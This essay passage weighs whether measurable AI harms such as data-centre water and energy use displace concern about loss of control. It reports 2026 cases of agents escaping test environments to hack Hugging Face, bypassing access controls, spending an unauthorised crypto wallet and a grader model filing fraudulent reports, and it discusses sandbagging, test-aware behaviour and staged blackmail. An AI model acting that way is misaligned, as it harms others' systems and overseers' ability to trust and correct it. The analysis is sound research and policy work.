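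In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure test environments and hacked into companies. People could now count cases of loss of control in its mildest sense.

The number of known incidents depended on who was looking for them. OpenAI did not disclose another episode, in which its agents had written to outside websites. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered it from about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that OpenAI then said it was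 past time to define standards for sharing such incidents. OpenAI released its first six reports under a new framework on 17 September, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, writing for Fortune, describes some of them:

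- An agent got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. It had questioned in its chain of thought whether this was ethical.
- A model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and used them to make a payment.
- On 6 October, a model whose job was to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

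These cases are better evidence than a staged test because the agents affected real systems that belonged to other people. But 19 cases do not give a probability of catastrophe.

The 19 cases cannot be converted into a rate because the list does not include the total number of runs. Nineteen cases in a million runs would be a thousand times the rate of 19 in a billion. The list also omits any incidents OpenAI has not found. Most of the listed incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

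Better detection can also raise the number of reported incidents while behaviour improves. If agents misbehave 100 times in one year and monitors catch 10% of the cases, the company reports 10. If they misbehave 50 times the next year and monitors catch 40%, it reports 20. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation runs, so a longer list in 2027 would be hard to interpret.

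Even perfect records of minor incidents would provide little information about rare disasters. If agents complete a million similar, independent tasks without a catastrophe, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the chance per task is below about 3 in a million. At a billion tasks a year, this would allow up to about 3,000 catastrophes annually. Estimates are most needed when a new generation of agents is released, but the assumption of similar tasks fails then because each generation is more capable and has more permissions than the last.

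Oil companies can use small leaks to track the risk of an explosion because engineers know how one leads to the other. The UN panel tried to make a similar connection for AI by examining how the mechanisms behind the Hugging Face breach could cause greater harm in more capable agents. It neither predicted severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable. For premise 3, this means there is now an incomplete record of minor loss of control, while assessments of severe loss of control still depend on expert judgement.

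### What safety frameworks test and what they leave to judgement

Measurability can also influence what people who already take loss of control seriously choose to work on. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. In these documents, companies typically set levels of dangerous capability and promise stronger protection when a model reaches one. Google DeepMind, for example, describes protocols for detecting when its models reach such levels.

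Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a risk had to be measurable, as well as plausible and severe, to become a "tracked category" with formal thresholds. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualified. Several abilities closer to loss of control did not qualify, and OpenAI put them in a separate group for further research. These included self-replication, undermining safeguards and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test).

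This is unusually direct evidence for premise 2, because the company wrote rules that favored measurable risks. This was sensible, since a commitment based on a threshold nobody can test would be meaningless. The research group also gave the less measurable risks a route to formal status. Until then, evidence about those risks did not automatically trigger the same protections.

The Gemini 4 Argon report has a different balance. Google devotes 12 pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, seven to cybersecurity, and 27 to loss of control before a separate assessment of the model's alignment begins. Of those 27 pages, 11 compare the model with set capability levels, and another 11 make a "holistic assessment" that includes a list of key assumptions. Google therefore gave the risk substantial attention even though it was hard to measure. Where tests were not enough, it used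 judgement and stated the assumptions behind it so that critics could examine them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also requires developers who sign it to assess every model with systemic risk for four named risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code has detailed testing requirements. For instance, evaluators must try to bring out a model's full abilities and document their methods so that others can check them.

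It is less precise about how to interpret the results. Developers define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on capabilities, but they can use other criteria if tiers do not suit a risk. They can estimate probability and severity in numbers or in words, and they decide whether a less specific danger, such as concentration of power, counts as a systemic risk. Two companies could therefore run the same test on equally capable models and reach different conclusions about whether to release them.

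Nobody knows enough to write a more precise rule. Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to say how capable a model must be before the risk of it undermining control is high enough that safeguards should be required. A regulator could still set a numerical threshold, but companies might then focus on it even if it proved a poor guide to the risk.

### Gradual disempowerment

Tests and incident reports are both ways of finding cases where an AI system does something wrong. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose its influence even if no such case occurs.

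1. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers.
2. AI takes over more of this work, because organisations that use it outcompete those that do not.
3. Institutions that no longer depend on people have less reason to respond to them, and voting or consumer choice becomes less effective.
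4. Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. A company that needs few workers, for example, can still use its wealth to influence the laws on AI.

Governments that live on oil revenue need less from taxpayers and often respond to them less. AI could make institutions less responsive to people in a similar way, but this change could affect most institutions at once and become impossible to reverse.

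Many of the usual figures could look good while people lost control. Output would rise, services would become cheaper, and a log of AI incidents might remain empty because every system did what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators such as the shares of income that go to human labour and to AI. But labour's share can fall for other reasons, including growing monopolies, and people without jobs can still have political power.

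Early employment data show how hard such signals are to interpret. Bengio and colleagues cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found fewer jobs for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. We can't tell from either result whether governments or companies have become less responsive to people.

Retired people are a counterexample to the argument that political influence depends on labour. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and governments spend heavily on them. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, pensioners benefit from institutions that still depend on people of working age, so their influence might not survive if that dependence ended. No country has stopped depending on its workers, so a few years of labour statistics cannot show whether pensioners would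 keep their influence.

Gradual disempowerment is the clearest example of a risk that a framework based on measurable capabilities would miss, because no single model crosses a threshold. One company also couldn't prevent it by withholding a model. Without a threshold, it is hard to tell how much attention the risk deserves, since a false alarm and a real but slow loss of human influence could produce similar figures for years.

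### Safetywashing

Researchers need measures too, if only to show that a method works. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether AI safety benchmarks measured anything different from general ability. They combined dozens of models' scores on tests of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge into a single capability score, which accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in those scores. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

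Scores on several safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general capabilities. The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgements, for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and for MT-Bench, which scores conversations. A developer could improve its results on all three by making a model more capable, without doing any work specifically on safety. Ren and colleagues used the term *safetywashing* for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

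On other benchmarks, more capable models tended to do worse. The correlation between capability and safety score was about −0.5 for MACHIAVELLI, which measures unethical behaviour in text-based games, and about −0.9 for WMDP, which treats knowledge useful for making weapons as unsafe. Results could also differ between two measures of the same quality. For *calibration*, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, Ren and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 using one common measure and only about 0.2 using another.

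A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. A more truthful model may well be safer, even if it is truthful because it knows more. But if ordinary commercial work already improves a quality, safety researchers can probably add more by working on something else. Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capability.

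*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) separates honesty from accuracy. It first establishes what a model believes and then puts pressure on the model to say something else. A model that sincerely gives a wrong answer counts as inaccurate but honest. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, a difference that a test like TruthfulQA could hide.

The 2024 correlations describe models that are now obsolete. Models are getting better at recognising tests, so a more capable model may get a better safety score by behaving well when it detects one. A benchmark designed to be unrelated to capability could then still become correlated with it. Besides removing the correlation, designers would need evidence that models behave the same way whether or not they detect a test.

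### Why AI may favour measurable goals

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a more general reason to worry about measurement in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). AI systems learn well by trial and error when someone can quickly score the results. It is easier to train a system to persuade voters than to help them work out which candidate would be better for the country, because an election result is easier to measure than the quality of a society. Similarly, it is easier to train a system to raise a company's profits than to benefit its customers, or to lower reported crime than to prevent crime.

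In the multitask model, people neglect unmeasured work because rewards draw their effort to what is measured. Christiano's argument applies even if nobody changes how they spend their time. Suppose a research group gives equal hours to a measurable problem and an unmeasurable one, and makes one unit of progress on each. If AI makes work on the measurable problem ten times as productive and work on the other twice as productive, the same hours now produce ten units on the first and two on the second. Progress on both has increased, but the ratio between them has risen from 1:1 to 5:1.

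Christiano feared that the two kinds of progress would interact harmfully. As AI gets better at pursuing proxies, the difference between a proxy and the real goal matters more, and people may try to correct for it with more proxies. For example, a regulator might respond to misleading profits with a new measure of customer satisfaction, and companies would then use AI to raise that measure too. Over time, people could lose the ability to steer society towards goals they cannot measure.

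Some small-scale evidence supports the mechanism. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. Bengio suspects something similar was behind the Hugging Face breach. According to Forlini, he thinks automated graders may have missed earlier cheating and rewarded it, which would have made later cheating more likely.

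The argument also depends on measurement staying as hard as it is now. AI could help people judge work they cannot easily score, and researchers are developing methods in which some AI systems oversee others. If these methods become reliable, people will be able to measure more of what they care about, and the imbalance will shrink. But researchers also need to test the methods, and in OpenAI's case the graders were among the systems that misbehaved.

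The response to the 2026 incidents shows how the same imbalance might arise in safety work. OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and engineers can test whether such a block holds. It also said it had improved how it grades alignment, which is much harder to verify. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that companies moved quickly to contain agents while their ability to detect loss of control lagged behind. The UN Scientific Panel on AI drew the immediate lesson that the developers had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Better containment could reduce the number of incidents without changing those goals.

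## Evidence on whether one AI concern displaces another

Premise 4 is that measured harms gain attention at the expense of loss of control and similar risks. Most researchers who have looked for a trade-off between AI concerns have tested the distraction claim, which is the reverse. Their findings help show whether people treat worries about AI as competing, but an effect can exist in only one direction. In Zhu's data, for example, news about the federal deficit raised concern about the recession, but recession news did not raise concern about the deficit.

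### Who made the distraction claim

The claim that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms became common in 2023. That May, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, argued in *Scientific American* that speculation about the end of humanity drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called existential risk a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needed to solve. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosophical reply to the *Nature* editorial, objects that people can care about both kinds of risk.

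Several critics had more in mind than a shortage of attention. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, list four effects that talk of existential risk supposedly has:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- It helps AI companies steer public debate towards the future.
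- It leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that talk of existential risk had caused any of these. They think the success of ChatGPT better explains the investment boom. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models and signed several bills on deepfakes, the opposite of what we would expect if existential risk were drawing attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the legislative record themselves.

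Premise 4 has a narrower basis than the distraction claim. Critics of existential-risk talk can point to companies that might benefit if the public worried about the distant future instead of current products. AI companies have little reason to promote alarm about their own water use, so premise 4 depends almost entirely on attention being scarce.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

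In each study, one group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats from AI, another read about immediate risks, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Depending on the study, participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years and how significant each would be if it happened. The table shows how much reading the existential headlines changed average ratings compared with reading nothing.

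| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
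| | Study 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would be expected to look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

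The existential headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but there was little sign that the headlines made them care less about immediate harms. Only one of the seven results on immediate harms was negative. In that result, from Study 2, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This fits the distraction claim, but the result narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold after adjustment.

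The distraction effect in Study 2 did not recur in Study 3. Study 3 was larger, and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random, so its estimate should be more precise. The unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as in Study 2 is unlikely. The significant increase in Study 1, which would suggest crowding in, also weakened when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test.

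The most relevant group for premise 4 is the participants who read only about immediate risks. If they ended up less concerned about existential risk than the control group, reading about present harms would have displaced that concern. The body of Hoes and Gilardi's article gives no estimate of this effect. Another researcher could calculate it from their public data, although the immediate risks they studied were ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses, not water use.

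Individual ratings also do not show every kind of displacement. A regulator who rates two dangers equally highly may still have money for only one inspector.

### When people read about AI's energy use

The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues comes closer to testing premise 4, because some participants read about a measured harm, AI's energy use. Reading about it made them more pessimistic about AI's effect on both humanity and the environment. Their ratings of AI's effect on their own life and work fell about half as much as their ratings for humanity, but the declines for life and work did not hold up when the researchers did not adjust for participants' characteristics.

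The message about AI saving energy in buildings, by contrast, had no clear effect on ratings of AI's impact on humanity. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this may be because the positive text was about buildings, while the negative one was about AI more generally. Yet the positive message did make people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, although chatbots have little to do with heating systems. People seem to group very different technologies together as "AI". If so, bad news about a data centre could make them more wary of the AI systems running in it.

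That would be crowding in, but people can take a gloomier view of AI without paying more attention to loss of control. A reader might conclude from the energy figures that AI is wasteful and overhyped, and then find it harder to believe that it could escape human control. The experiment had no question that would distinguish this reader from one who had become more worried about losing control.

### Searches, followers, grants and policy in 2023

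Survey experiments usually measure people's reactions within minutes of reading a headline. In a 2023 analysis that Swoboda and colleagues cite, Erich Grunewald looked for effects over several months. Interest in existential risk had surged that spring. If the distraction claim was right, people working on AI's present harms should have received less attention afterwards.

He first used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects, controlling for interest in AI as a whole. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The fall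 in copyright searches is weak evidence of distraction because people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

Prominent critics of AI's present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as quickly during and after the surge as before it. In 2023, the Ford and MacArthur foundations gave major grants to groups working on those harms, and in November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work.

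Government policy also mostly contradicted the claim that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most capable models. The Bletchley Park summit a few days later supports the critics better, since three of its four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential risk. The British organisers replied that other international bodies were already working on issues such as bias.

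Grunewald considered each kind of evidence weak on its own. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have approved some of the 2023 grants before the surge. New AI models raised interest in nearly every AI subject, and a simple statistical adjustment can't fully separate that from the effect of existential-risk talk. Critics who gained followers might have gained even more without that talk. Grunewald works in AI governance and described himself as closer to the existential-risk side.

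His analysis covers a period when the hard-to-measure risk was the newer concern. By 2026, public concern about data centres was also growing quickly, which allows a better test of whether attention to a measured harm displaces attention to a hard-to-measure one.

### Polls that ask about several AI risks

In autumn 2026, Americans were worried about both AI's environmental impact and its potential threat to human survival. Concern about the environmental impact had risen by 12 points in a year. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

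A week later, the Associated Press and NORC polled adults on how important various goals should be for the government. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Protecting workers got about the same support, and most also gave high priority to minimising environmental harm.

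It would be surprising for human control to rank so near the top of people's goals if figures for water and energy were displacing concern about loss of control. In another poll, conducted in October for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, the order of people's worries also did not follow how measurable the harms are. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the share who saw a high risk of each outcome.

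| Possible result of AI's growth | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Economists have standard measures of inequality, but there is no agreed measure of people's ability to make decisions without AI. Even so, more respondents saw a high risk of losing that ability than a high risk of inequality. The low figure for extinction is consistent with the 73% in the Quinnipiac poll, because someone can be concerned about an outcome without thinking the risk is high.

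Asking people to choose between two concerns can reveal competition that doesn't show up when they rate each one separately. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of adults said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Neither concern is a measured harm like water use, so the poll does not test premise 4.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24 AI risks, the three they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. The centralisation of power came second with 23.5%, so a risk with no agreed measure can still rank high, at least among experts. But no risk was chosen by much more than a quarter of the group, so even experts would struggle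 to agree on what is being neglected.

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to give environmental harm a high priority, and also more likely to see a high risk of extinction (40% against 24%). They are more worried about AI in general, too. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called its risks very serious. These differences make it less plausible that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, since groups that worried more about the environment should then worry less about extinction. The same pattern would also appear if distrust of AI companies caused both concerns and neither affected the other.

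The same caution applies to the timing. AI agents had broken into companies' systems that summer, executives were warning about the technology, and a midterm election campaign was under way. These events could have raised several concerns at once, and worry about human survival might have risen further if nobody had been arguing about data centres.

### News coverage and campaign messages

People can hold many worries at once, but newspaper editors and campaign managers have to choose between subjects. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares how news outlets divided their coverage among types of AI risk. In the United States, misinformation received about a fifth of the coverage from both left-leaning (21.6%) and right-leaning (20.8%) outlets. AI system safety, the category that includes loss of control, received little coverage. When right-leaning outlets covered it,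 they focused on AI that could cause mass harm or escape human control.

Misinformation is a poor example of a measured harm, because researchers disagree about how much false content people see and whether it changes what they do. Its prominence therefore suggests that reporters choose subjects for reasons other than measurability. These figures are shares of coverage, so they cannot show whether stories about one risk replaced stories about another. A better test would count articles about data centres and articles about loss of control in each month of 2026, then check whether there were fewer loss-of-control articles than events such as the Hugging Face breach would normally produce.

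Campaigners have a practical reason to avoid messages about existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A campaign with money for only one advertisement would do better to make it about jobs than about extinction.

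Concern about one AI risk could plausibly displace work on another in this way, but the effect doesn't depend on measurement. The explanations in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* include people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty imagining exponential growth and the lack of any obvious link between extinction and their own lives. A precise probability of losing control of AI would not remove those obstacles. The test also predates the incidents of 2026, which gave campaigners concrete examples.

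### Laws, ballot measures and money

A simple count of legal restrictions seems to support premise 4. By March 2026, more than 100 American communities had paused data-centre construction and 12 states were considering statewide pauses (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). In the November midterm elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict data centres (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026). Laws on the safety of the most advanced models, such as California's SB 53, are much rarer.

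But the two kinds of law are not comparable. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and many of them can decide what companies build on local land. A county can't control how a company trains a model in another state, but a California law can affect models used everywhere, because several leading developers have their headquarters there. A hundred local pauses may therefore change the AI industry less than one state law, and the difference in numbers mostly reflects which governments have the power to act.

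A more useful question is whether politicians who worked on data centres neglected loss of control. In September 2026, when data centres were already an election issue, Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes calls from industry and government to pause the most advanced AI development. Even President Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax", met company leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Loss of control had reached the policy agenda, although Congress had done little about it.

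Different AI concerns could also compete for philanthropic funding, but much of the money comes from separate sources. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic AI risks, while Ford and MacArthur have supported groups concerned with present harms. A $1 million grant from Ford to a campaign about data centres would take money from AI safety researchers only if Ford would otherwise have funded them. Displacement is more likely when a foundation supports both causes from one budget.

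### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

One bill puts both concerns into the same text. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, having announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and a U.S. House version followed in June. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws to:

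- have the federal government review and approve AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the wealth it creates;
- ensure that new data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or worsen climate change;
- let affected communities approve or reject each data centre;
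- deny data centres government subsidies and make them create union jobs.

One of the laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Solving every problem with water and electricity would not be enough to meet the bill's conditions, because they also include AI safety, which is listed first.

The bill's opening section quotes technology executives on job losses, and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton on a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". It says little about local environmental harm, mentioning a data centre's electricity use once and never mentioning water. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Sanders's office presents the ban partly as a way to prevent a race to build dangerous AI.

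Its reporting rules, by contrast, would require the energy secretary to publish each data centre's water use, energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and number of jobs, among other things, every three months. None of the required items covers what the AI systems inside can do or whether any have acted outside human direction. As expected from premise 2, officials would have to report the measurable harms, while safety remains a broad standard with no test attached. However, the energy department is an unlikely body to assess AI models, and Congress could give that job to another agency in the later laws.

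A review required only at release would also come too late for harms that occur during testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation, so such a review might not have prevented the breach.

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill aimed at loss of control. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

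Sanders's first bill, on data centres, already quoted Hinton on extinction, so his concern did not grow out of a campaign about water. His move to a bill about superintelligence within six months looks like crowding in, but more likely data centres gave him a popular and physical target for a worry he already had. Neither bill had passed by December 2026, and one senator's career cannot show how legislators in general behave.

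### What opponents of data centres want

After the midterms, Sanders told the Senate that the votes against data centres were "an unmistakable message" and called on it to ban superintelligence, but voters may have meant something else. In the August poll on people's main worry about a nearby data centre, many more people named higher electricity costs than water use. Someone trying to keep their bills down could vote for a local restriction without any view on whether AI might escape human control.

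If local costs are the main motive, the campaign against data centres probably takes few people away from AI safety. Its volunteers might otherwise have campaigned about roads or schools, or stayed at home.

Polls about motives can miss a more general dislike of AI, though. Asking for someone's main worry allows only one answer, and it is easier to tell a stranger about higher bills than about a vague fear of the technology. In the Pew surveys, opinion of data centres worsened during 2026 even on jobs and tax revenue, which would be surprising if people were thinking only about their own bills.

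Giella cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area and a Politico poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. If both figures describe the same population, at least 37% of adults (70 + 67 − 100) hold both views. The true share could be much larger, but these totals cannot show whether one concern led to the other.

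Safety campaigners who recruit from this overlap would be relying on an unstable alliance. A state could satisfy many opponents by making data centres pay for their own grid connections, as Ohio has begun to do. People who joined because of their bills might then leave, even though nothing had been done about loss of control. The Moratorium Act is meant to prevent this by tying the two demands together, but Congress could separate them at any stage.

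An alliance might also harm the safety cause by making it more partisan. In the poll that Fortune reports, most Democrats and most Republicans wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but Democrats were more likely to care about environmental harm. If voters came to see loss of control as part of an environmental campaign, some Republicans might stop supporting action on it. Concern about water would then have displaced concern about loss of control through party loyalty, even if people had enough attention for both.

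### Where crowding out is still plausible

The evidence against premise 4 is strongest for public concern. Neither the experiments nor the polls show that learning about a measured harm makes people less worried about catastrophe, and the energy experiment gives some reason to expect that it makes them more worried. The evidence is less clear on whether AI concerns compete for people's limited time. The studies of COVID-19 and climate change found that attention could fall sharply while worry stayed much the same, so people who tell pollsters they fear losing control of AI may still spend their free time at meetings about a data centre.

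Crowding out is most plausible among people who must deal with both subjects in a fixed amount of time. Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and its legislature normally meets for about 60 days in even-numbered years and fewer in odd ones. A committee there that spends a week on electricity rates has one week less for everything else. That week might otherwise have gone to AI safety, but it could equally have gone to a bill on school computers. Legislators who learn how the industry works in one hearing may also be better prepared for the next.

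Researchers could use the 47 ballot measures to test this by comparing places where a petition for a vote on data centres narrowly gathered enough signatures with places where one narrowly failed. The two groups should have had similar attitudes to AI beforehand. If local newspapers and legislators then gave less attention to loss of control in the places that held a vote, that would be the first direct evidence for premise 4. If they gave it more, the campaign about data centres would have helped to bring the less measurable risk into local politics.

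## Whether giving priority to measured harms is a mistake

Premise 5 is that people could have divided their effort better between measured harms and hard-to-measure risks. No survey or experiment can settle this, because it depends partly on how much someone values a benefit they can confirm compared with one they cannot. Some critics think AI policy already gives speculative dangers too much weight, and would see a shift towards harms with known victims as an improvement.

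### The case for known harms

An official who tackles a measured harm can usually identify some of the people it hurts. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan points to warehouse workers who have their movements dictated by an algorithm, and to content moderators who suffer trauma from the material they review. He argues that societies could reduce such harms through ordinary politics, but that talk of superintelligence draws attention and regulation towards hypothetical systems.

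Officials can also check whether a remedy for a measured harm has worked. When researchers repeated the Gender Shades test, they found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen. If a government spent money on preventing loss of control and no catastrophe followed, nobody could tell whether the money had made any difference.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, object to the expected-value calculations behind many warnings of catastrophe. An *expected value* is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. They write that the method works best when probabilities come from repeated trials, such as coin flips, whereas probabilities for advanced AI are personal judgements. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people gives a result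 that outweighs every present concern. The calculation also leaves out the view, held by many people, that no benefit elsewhere can justify violating a basic right.

These arguments support giving priority to present harms more than to measured ones. Some present harms, such as damage to dignity or to the health of a democracy, have no agreed unit of measurement. Loi and colleagues complain that the large hypothetical numbers used in arguments about extinction draw attention away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify. A policy of putting measured harms first would neglect much of what AlgorithmWatch wants to protect.

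### Doubts about power-seeking AI

Another reason to put measured harms first is the belief that catastrophe is unlikely. One leading argument for expecting catastrophe is that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) replies that the argument needs a much stronger claim, that many AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people and the law.

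Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues concerns an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. Shutdown is a single state the agent can never leave. If we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, keeping more options open is the best choice more often than shutting down.

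Thorstad doubts that such shuffling reveals much about the values an agent would acquire in training. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. So either developers have an easy way to make agents safe, or counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

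He concludes that the unprecedented policy interest in existential risk from AI needs a correspondingly strong argument. But a flaw in one argument for catastrophe does not show that catastrophe is unlikely. Gradual disempowerment, for example, could happen without any AI system seeking power.

Some of Thorstad's evidence is also weak. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research into a cure for cancer, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model's answer to an ethical question may not predict its behaviour, and models have attempted blackmail in staged tests.

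### Pascal's mugging

Another worry about unmeasured risks is that speculation has no limit, since anyone can describe a bigger disaster. The extreme form of this worry is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward.

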